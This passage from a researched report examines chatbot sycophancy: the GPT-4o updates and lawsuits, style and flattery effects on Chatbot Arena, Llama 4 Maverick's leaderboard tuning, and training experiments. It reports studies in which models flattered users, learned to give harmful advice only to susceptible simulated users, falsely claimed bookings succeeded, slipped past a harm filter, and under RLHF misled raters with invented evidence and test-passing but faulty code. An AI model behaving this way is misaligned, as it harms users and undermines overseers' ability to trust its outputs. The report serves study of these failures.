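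GG and its successors remained the default until August. The *Times* reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how many of the people would have fallen ill anyway, and OpenAI maintains that the chatbot's causal role is uncertain. After August, the company analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate has the same limitation, because it doesn't compare users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT.

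A well-designed A/B test could have helped here. Suppose each group has 100,000 users and a new version doubles the share of people with such signs from 0.07% to 0.14%. The new version's group would then have 140 cases instead of 70, a difference that chance would almost never produce. A company that counted cases would easily find the problem, but one that measured only activity might just see a slightly better average, because a few dozen more people were using the product for hours a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in spring 2025 OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for psychological distress.

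### The objective OpenAI stated in August

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. ChatGPT would start suggesting breaks during long sessions. OpenAI also said it was working on measures of long-term usefulness, so that it wouldn't have to rely on whether someone liked an answer in the moment.

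The statement rules out some of the measures behind feeds and games, but OpenAI still uses another, whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits, like Bing's sessions per user, are a better guide to usefulness than message counts. But people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them, and HH reportedly beat its rivals on daily return rate, among other measures.

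Return visits are especially hard to interpret for the heaviest users. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had run a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because unhappy people may turn to chatbots more. Even so, a company can't assume that its heaviest users are the ones doing best.

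OpenAI argued that its interests match its users' because people who get real help will subscribe for the long term. Within days, some subscribers were demanding that the company bring back the model it was trying to replace.

### GPT-5 and the campaign for GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Platformer judged the new models clearly better at coding and creative writing, among other things, and thought they made things up less often. OpenAI removed the old models at the same time, and many users were furious. Some said the new model was cold. One told Altman that the upgrade had "killed off someone" they had come to see as a friend. OpenAI quickly gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again.

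Altman sought a middle position between the two groups. At a dinner with journalists that month, he said OpenAI would try to let people use ChatGPT the way they wanted, but not so freely that it accidentally exploited people in fragile mental states (Fortune, 2025). In October he said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and OpenAI began to offer a choice of personalities, such as "friendly" and "quirky".

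Commercial pressure had grown by then. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the *Times*. He declared a "Code Orange", and an attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In early December Altman declared a "code red" and called for "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that he gave topping leaderboards such as LM Arena as an example.

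In that memo, OpenAI asked for more use of user signals, which it had blamed in April, while trying to raise a measure that had favoured the April update. This doesn't necessarily mean it planned to bring back flattery. OpenAI says that it has adjusted its training so that user feedback doesn't carry too much weight, and that it balances this feedback against expert review. User signals also contain plenty of legitimate information about slow or useless answers.

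On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had more of the warmth its admirers had asked for. According to To Vima's article, officials also said in internal meetings that they had found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm, a reason missing from the announcement. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, most of them to save the model, but the company went ahead with the retirement.

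### Did users cause the flattery or correct it?

On one reading of this history, users' choices pulled ChatGPT toward flattery. Users picked flattering answers in side-by-side comparisons, the model learned from those picks, and users then preferred HH in the A/B test. When OpenAI released a less agreeable model, enough users objected that the company restored the old one and made later models warmer.

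On the other reading, feedback from a wider public corrected a misleading metric. Users complained within two days, and OpenAI withdrew the update within five. The company then built the tests it had lacked and later released a less sycophantic model, even though some customers hated it.

The second reading needs an explanation for why people liked HH in the A/B test but complained about it after launch. Part of the explanation may be that these were different people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users, and OpenAI hasn't published figures showing that ratings or return visits fell after the launch. Most people may have gone on enjoying HH until OpenAI withdrew it.

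Another explanation is that the launch gave users information that A/B test participants lacked. A participant sees only their own conversations, where a compliment might be deserved. After the launch, people could compare conversations on social media and see that the chatbot was calling everyone a genius, which made the compliment worthless. This allowed them to spot a problem that the test metric had missed.

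But public complaints work best against sudden changes. HH was so much more flattering than GG that people noticed over a weekend. GG caused less of an outcry, and the strange emails executives received in March came from delighted users. If OpenAI had reached the same level of flattery through ten small updates, users might have missed the drift, as a series of short A/B tests can.

The attachment to GPT-4o supports the first reading, because the users who loved it were defending a model that even OpenAI considered too agreeable. OpenAI said their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Their loyalty also kept GPT-4o available for another six months after the company first tried to remove it.

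But the same loyalty can be taken as evidence that users were correcting a mistake in the other direction. By the end, anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to pay at least $20 a month and select it from a submenu for every new chat. That is more deliberate than tapping a thumb icon, and closer to the choices people make in advance than to the impulses that Allcott and colleagues measured. Many of these users also gave reasons. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer, told the *Journal* that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him repair his relationship with his parents. Others wanted it for creative work. Since GPT-5 was both less flattering and less warm, their protest doesn't show whether they missed the flattery or the warmth.

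The 0.1% figure measures how many people cared enough to pay for GPT-4o and search for it. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, while the *Journal* reported that it could be hundreds of thousands. Most users couldn't choose GPT-4o without paying, and few people change a default even when doing so is free, as Meta found with hidden like counts. The figure therefore doesn't settle how much demand there was for a sycophantic chatbot, because it leaves out people who would have been content with GPT-4o as the default but didn't seek it out. Hundreds of millions of people had apparently been content with it for more than a year.

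The evidence suggests that users limit how much flattery they will accept, but that this limit is higher than is good for them. That fits the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which the warmest chatbots put people off. HH seems to have exceeded the limit, while GG seems to have stayed below it. Public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw HH within days. GPT-4o remained available for more than nine months after that. OpenAI removed it after news investigations, lawsuits and an internal judgment about safety, although the users who spoke up wanted to keep it.

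### Lawsuits and internal records

Some of the missing numbers may come out in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. ChatGPT had periodically suggested that he call a crisis line, but it had also discouraged him from telling his family and given him harmful instructions. He began discussing suicide with it in March, so his case concerns GPT-4o more than the April update. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (July 2026) described the lawsuit as bringing chatbot sycophancy before a jury. By then, a California judge had consolidated 13 suits over suicides, breakdowns and at least one killing. Lawyers for the families argue that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety.

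State governments have taken up the same argument. On 12 June 2026, a group of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on both sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued in October, alleging that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). These are accusations, and a company could make a chatbot agreeable for ordinary reasons. OpenAI's test results for HH and GG would be better evidence than either side's description of OpenAI's motives, particularly if they show which users came back more often and what they talked about.

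OpenAI has responded partly by saying that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Both figures could be accurate and still not answer the complaint. If 99% of teenage users spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 1% spent five hours, the average would be just under 13 minutes.

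## Chatbot leaderboards: what voters reward when they compare two answers

The public website Chatbot Arena has collected millions of side-by-side choices between chatbot answers. They are similar to the choices OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, which it hasn't published. The site began in 2023 as an academic project, later became LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. Developers cite its rankings when they launch models, and at least one has tuned a model to do well there.

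### From votes to a ranking

A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so people can't judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

The operators fit the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use, but they score each chatbot instead of each answer. On Arena's scale, a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of the votes that aren't ties, and a 100-point lead means about 64%.

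These votes resemble the data used in human-feedback training much more closely than watch time or message counts do. The voter deliberately chooses between two answers to the same prompt, right after reading them. But unlike many paid raters, Arena's voters write their own prompts and follow no rating guidelines.

### Length, formatting and tone

In 2024 the site's operators, then called LMSYS, wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features of style to the ranking model:

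log-odds that A wins = (score of A − score of B) + Σ γ × (difference in style)

The difference in length is (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B), rescaled so that the features are comparable. Twenty extra words therefore matter a lot between short answers and hardly at all between long ones. The operators treated headings, lists and bold text in the same way. The coefficient γ measures how much a feature helps when the two models are equally strong:

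| Feature | γ with all four features | γ with formatting only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

If length is measured in standard deviations, as it usually is, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time against an answer from an equally strong model. A 43-point lead in the leaderboard ratings would have the same effect. When length isn't accounted for, formatting looks important mainly because longer answers contain more of it.

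Controlling for style moved some models a long way. "Hard prompts" are a more demanding subset of the questions, and several of these ranks are ties:

| Model | Overall rank | With style control | Hard prompts | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
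| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

The two small models fell furthest. This fits the general forecast, because a small model can produce a long, neat answer more easily than a better one. But the regression can't separate padding from substance. LMSYS concedes that an answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning, which would also make it better.

Later studies also find that voters favour certain styles of presentation, though the details vary. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a smaller experiment with ten main models, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, but lists and bold text had larger coefficients than length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from an arena backed by the French government and found that bold text and a varied vocabulary correlated most consistently with winning. Style control adjusts only for the features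 it measures, and Arena's original four did not include vocabulary.

In April 2025 the operators added emoji and tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. One example of a very positive answer uses more than 200 words and several emoji to name the actor who owned a Doberman called Kirk. These are raw win rates, so they would be inflated if better models also tend to write more cheerful answers. In the regression, a very positive tone had a coefficient of only 0.03, compared with 0.24 for length, and emoji had almost no effect. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

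Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, looked at a wider range of traits. They had a language model judge which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, then compared its choice with the human vote. Their measure runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no relationship:

| More common in winning answers | | More common in losing answers | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 0.17 | Concise | −0.09 |
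| Verbose | 0.16 | Avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| Factually correct | 0.11 | Admits limits or uncertainty | −0.05 |
| Gives examples | 0.10 | Refuses | −0.05 |
| Confident | 0.10 | Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

These effects are small. If the two answers always differed in length, 0.16 would mean that voters picked the longer one 58% of the time. The last row matters for the specific forecast because a chatbot tuned to prolong conversations should ask more follow-up questions, which Arena's voters slightly disfavour. Their votes reward answers that look complete and confident, whereas Chai rewarded replies that kept users writing.

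### Agreement with the voter

Flattery is a more serious problem than length. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade 12,759 Arena examples in which the user had made a claim. The winning answer validated the user more than the losing one did in 28% of cases, equally in 52% and less in 20%. When the answers differed in this, the more validating one won 59% of the time.

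The gap between "more" and "less" was 14 percentage points for valid factual claims, where validation is often the right response, and 23 points for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid. That figure is uncertain because some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about 13 points. In another dataset, designed to study differences in values and annotated by people from five countries, the gap for the same kind of claim was −2 points. Whether people prefer undeserved agreement seems to depend on who they are and what they think they have been asked to judge.

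Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and mostly appropriate, which counts against the view that people simply vote for flattery. Their conclusion is less reassuring once training amplifies the preference. Under the formula for ideal training with β = 0.1, a 59% preference would raise the share of more validating answers from 10% in the starting model to about 80%. This assumes that the reward model learns to favour agreement in general. A better reward model would learn to favour agreement when the user is right, and the valid claims in the data give it some basis for learning this.

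### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the leaderboard, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version people could download was a different model. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison at first credited the released model with second place, then added a correction after noticing the wording of Meta's announcement.

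The operators said, in a statement Willison quotes, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the entry to optimize for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests and added the released version to the site. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. By 12 April the released Maverick ranked 32nd.

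Two versions of one model ranked about thirty places apart, and comparing them is the closest thing to a public demonstration of what tuning for these votes produces. The experimental version's traits match those the regressions found in other companies' models, and it fell in the rankings when the operators controlled for tone as well as style. The emoji themselves probably won few votes. They may have come with the cheerful tone, as may also have happened with Meta's AI characters.

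Meta hasn't explained how it trained the experimental version, so outsiders can't tell how much of its style came from training on human votes and how much from instructing the model to be chatty. Ranks also exaggerate differences. The Decoder noted that scores were often very close and that some older models ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Meta entered the crowd-pleasing version but gave developers a plainer one, which shows that the leaderboard's influence has limits.

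### Picking the best of many variants

Meta had also been testing other versions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 27 private models from Meta and ten from Google on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. A developer could test many variants anonymously and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

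Choosing the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result even if all the models are equally good. If each score has a standard error of s points, the highest will on average be too high by about 0.6s for two variants, 1.5s for ten, 2.0s for 27 and 2.2s for 50. A new model with a 95% margin of ±20 points has a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical models would on average appear about 20 points better than it is.

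The researchers tried this on the real site by submitting the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also simulated a developer with 20 variants and found a gain of about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper still gives an earlier figure of 100 points for ten variants.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the 100-point simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that the real effect is around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, that new votes after release soon remove any advantage from luck, and that every developer may test variants if the site has capacity. On the last point, Singh and colleagues had already reported finding no private models from academic laboratories, and they suspect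 that only some developers knew private testing was available.

The operators are right that more votes reduce the effect of luck, but real differences between the variants remain. Suppose 27 variants differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the standard error of each score is also 10. The best-scoring variant will then appear about 28 points better than average but will really be about 14 points better. More votes would remove the 14 points due to luck and confirm the other 14. The operators regard this real lead as a benefit, saying it is good if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. Whether it is a benefit depends on why voters preferred the winner, because a variant would keep its lead whether it got more facts right or used more bold text.

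Developers can also learn the voters' taste from the site's conversations. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena points out that a language model judged that test, so it doesn't measure how people would have voted.

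### The case for the votes

Arena's votes still contain a good deal of information about quality. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform's methods, found that the crowd's votes agreed well with experts' votes. In *RSI Arena*, ratings from votes correlated at 0.73 with the ten models' progress on benchmarks, and at 0.72 after style control. Factual correctness was also the third-strongest trait in the data Findeis and colleagues examined, even though voters often can't check the facts.

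Experts share some of the crowd's tastes, which makes their agreement with it weaker support. In another dataset that Findeis and colleagues analysed, two sets of expert judgments scored 0.30 and 0.32 for favouring the more verbose answer, compared with 0.37 for both sets from non-experts. Either longer answers are more useful or experts are almost as likely as non-experts to favour padding, and we can't tell which from these data.

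Harder prompts help more because a demanding technical question gives voters something to judge besides presentation. The hard-prompt rankings placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet second even before style control. But GPT-4o-mini also did better on hard prompts than overall until the operators controlled for style. In November 2025 the site introduced Arena Expert, a still narrower category for the most specialized 5.5% of prompts. It separates models more sharply, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

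### The leaderboard in late 2026

Style control is now the default view of the main text leaderboard. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October 2026, with 1528 points. In early September, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) had reported that Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ± 5 and that the whole top ten scored above 1492. A 15-point lead means winning 52% of votes. With gaps that small, a minor stylistic advantage that the controls miss could decide which model comes first.

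Developers can still test several variants privately. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says that a model tested anonymously keeps a "preliminary" label after release until it receives enough fresh votes. To get a leaderboard score before release, a developer must confirm in writing that the public model will be identical. These rules address lucky scores and a repeat of Maverick, but they don't prevent developers from selecting for whatever voters happen to like. Arena also has more money at stake, since its paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

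Arena has begun to use people's behaviour as well as their votes. Since June 2026, a separate leaderboard has ranked AI agents partly by signals such as whether users download the files an agent makes, express disapproval or have to retry. One of these signals gave agents credit for fixing a mistake after a user corrected them, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. In September, Arena changed the formula to count every turn it could judge.

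## Experiments that train models on approval

OpenAI and Meta both wanted to keep their users, so it's hard to tell how much of their chatbots' drift came from commercial pressure and how much from the training itself. Laboratory experiments can help separate the two, because researchers optimize answers for approval alone, with no product to sell and no target for time spent or return visits. Some researchers also check the results against answers they know to be correct.

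### What raters rewarded in 2023

Most of this work builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study led by researchers at Anthropic. They tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five tended to side with the user. The chatbots praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

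All five models had gone through training on human feedback, so the team looked for a cause in the feedback. It took 15,000 pairs of answers from comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 marked which answer in each pair was more truthful, more friendly, more assertive and so on, for 23 features in all. A regression then predicted the raters' choices from these marks:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ α × φ)

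For each feature, φ is 1 if A has more of it, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and α is the feature's weight. The regression correctly predicted 71% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was sometimes stronger. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

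A second test used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum. The reward model behind Claude 2 gave a persuasive answer that agreed with the user a higher score than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to pick the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

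The team picked each of these agreeing answers from 4,096 drafts, so they were unusually good. The results therefore show how well skilled flattery could do, but not how often ordinary flattery wins. The 95% figure probably also reflects a dislike of curt answers.

Further optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 drafts produced responses that adopted fewer of the user's wrong answers and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly repeated these misattributions and tailored its feedback to the user's tastes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed.

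The team also added a line to the reward model's input in which the user asked for the truth. The same reward model then selected less sycophantic answers. It could evidently detect many sycophantic answers, but without the request it didn't score them low enough.

### When training increases agreement and when it doesn't

The theory by Shapira and colleagues allows for both outcomes. When training is light, the result depends on how raters choose between agreeing and correcting answers, averaged in log-odds, so a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. In this invented example, raters slightly prefer mild agreement to a correction, by the 6 points that Sharma and colleagues found for the strongest features, but they nearly always reject outrageous flattery:

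| Type of answer | Starting share | Chance of beating a correction | Share after ideal training at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 90% | | 47% |
| Agrees mildly | 9% | 56% | 53% |
| Flatters outrageously | 1% | 5% | almost 0% |

The two kinds of agreeing answer score on average 0.08 points below a correction, so very light training would make agreement slightly rarer. At β = 0.1, the outrageous answers disappear and the mild ones dominate, so a developer who tested only for outrageous flattery would see an improvement.

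Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap between the scores that real reward models give to agreeing and correcting answers. For each question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of drafts by a different chatbot made agreement more common on those questions, as the theory predicts, and less common on the rest.

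For most of these questions, optimization favoured true answers, so the overall effect depends on which questions a developer trains on. That may be why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, a chatbot was more sycophantic overall after full reinforcement learning than before it. The questions were mostly factual, with answers that a good reward model could identify, so they may not be a good guide to personal advice.

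Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training makes models more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, because they hold the same misconceptions that appear in their prompts. Thumbs-up ratings and Arena votes both come from such people. Data from Bhattacharjee and colleagues loosely support this. In Anthropic's crowdworker data, the winning answer was more validating than the losing one in 36% of comparisons and less validating in 25%, a slightly larger gap than on Arena. But for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the gap was only 3 points, compared with 23 on Arena. Arena's voters are more likely to be asking about their own lives, but the two sets of conversations also differ in many other ways.

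The theory also gives the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the example above, subtracting 0.23 points from every agreeing answer would hold the total at 10%. Building a detector that can tell when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees with the mistaken belief is harder, since training would exploit the detector's mistakes too.

### Agreement without human raters

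A language model can also judge answers during training, using written criteria instead of people's choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified 20 values likely to make such a judge favour agreement, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model against criteria that either emphasised one of these values or played it down. After 1,000 steps, emphasising a value had produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. Among values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

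Three points is a modest effect, given that the values were chosen to cause trouble. But the result shows that a developer can introduce some sycophancy by asking for qualities most people would want in an assistant, even without users, engagement data or human raters.

Friendliness may have a similar side effect. In *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want to hear* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), the five models that gave more wrong answers after training to sound warmer also became 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. The researchers trained for warmth directly, so this doesn't establish that training on raters' choices would have the same effect, but it suggests that raters could encourage agreement just by preferring a friendly tone.

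Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement, and found that context could increase inappropriate agreement without any additional training. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised it by 7 points, the largest effect they measured at the point of use. An earlier conversation also raised it, even if it came from a different user, while a long stretch of unrelated analysis lowered it slightly. Memory features supply similar context, so a chatbot with memory could agree more than an identically trained one without it.

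### Training on simulated users

Paid raters usually judge conversations that don't affect them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen if users gave the feedback themselves. They simulated the users with language models because training a possibly manipulative chatbot on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

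They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already gone through safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, who gave some conversations a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. Training made the approved kind of reply more likely, and the next round used the updated model. There were four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned to do |
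|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the fault | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | Having gone ahead and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks so that the user goes ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

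Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed it.

In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. For the therapy setting, the team then made only 2% of users susceptible. The background information described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent people who rewarded sound advice. The trained model encouraged the susceptible users' harmful wishes and gave nearly everyone else proper advice. It still singled out the susceptible users when the background information didn't call them gullible.

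This can happen even though all users share one model. In the formula for ideal training, the reward for an answer depends on the whole prompt, including anything the conversation reveals about the user. If the model can tell the two groups apart, it can give each group answers that group rates highly, and the ratings from the 98% don't prevent harm to the other 2%. If it can't, harmful advice scores badly because the majority's ratings dominate. Heavy spenders in games affect a product by moving its average, but these users could be harmed without moving the average much.

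### Why safeguards and standard tests failed

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to every round of training. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. But the models scored better on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have overestimated the improvement.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from inventing successful bookings. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York, which was harder for the filter to detect. In therapy-style chats and political questions, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations,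 but the model picked up the same tendencies from the borderline ones that remained.

The standard tests included Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and one for toxic language. Models trained on feedback from susceptible users often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ at all. A model that gives harmful advice only to these users will do so in about 20 of every 1,000 ordinary conversations, and never in a test that lacks the cues it responds to. The team recommends inspecting replies to the kinds of conversation used in training, which usually only the developer can do.

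Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers had a trained model write down its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such text doesn't necessarily reflect how a model reached its answer, but it might reassure a hurried reviewer.

The simulated users limit what these results can show about real products. Language models prompted by the researchers produced the ratings, so the experiment shows how training responds to exploitable feedback but not how many real people give it. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, and they describe the advice setting as unrealistic. In that setting, users enjoy the harmful act and then rate the chatbot higher. Real users also don't come with a written description of their weaknesses, although a chatbot with memory may build up something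 similar.

Meta's published account of its live training on users' heart reactions describes nothing as harmful as the therapy results. This is some evidence that training on ordinary user feedback won't cause harm that severe. But Meta's figures are averages, which could hide harm to a few users.

### Which chatbots people prefer

Experiments with real people support the less extreme part of this picture. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice on personal conflicts using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, yet eleven leading chatbots affirmed the writer's conduct 51% of the time. Reddit users may judge more harshly than a sensible friend would, but the chatbots also endorsed 47% of a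 set of actions that included lying and forging a signature.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a less agreeable one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, the effects were two to three times as large.

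People nonetheless rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted that chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Neither a neutral tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI reduced the effect on their judgment. The 2025 preprint of the same paper suggests that the effect arose partly because the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or how that person might see things.

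Participants reported only their intentions, straight after one conversation, and some may have apologised later. The comparison also can't show how much of the gap came from one chatbot making people more stubborn and how much from the other making them more conciliatory. Either way, ratings collected at the end of the conversation would have been higher for the chatbot that left people less willing to make up.

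Jason Lee (2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026) in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, an article on the Korean site Prism Agenda. The 438 participants discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them or, for comparison, a popular model with its usual settings. They liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. They felt they learned more from the challenging one and wrote it longer, more thoughtful messages. The popular model's effects were close to those of the validating one.

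People's sense that they learned something is weaker evidence of learning than a test result, and Lee's account includes no effect sizes. It also covers a single conversation on a single topic. Over months of use, people might grow to trust a chatbot that challenges them, or they might stop using it.

Raters often seem not to notice flattery, which they could discount if they did. Stanford (2026) reports that participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic and the less agreeable chatbots as equally objective. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three other experiments, in which people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. A developer that added a question about bias to its rating form might therefore penalise the disagreeable chatbot instead of the sycophantic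 one.

### Convincing wrong answers

Besides agreeing with people, a model can win undeserved approval by making its wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training has this effect, using two tasks with known solutions. In one, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to test it.

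The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One had learned from people who judged answers without a time limit, and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because their raters mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Training barely improved the share of correct answers in any of the three cases, but it had a large effect on the raters:

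| Source of the reward | Change in answers approved | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgments | +6.0 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31% → 46% | up 18 points |

The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. In the reading task, the trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence and built consistent but false arguments. In the programming task, they wrote harder-to-read code that passed the raters' tests but failed others.

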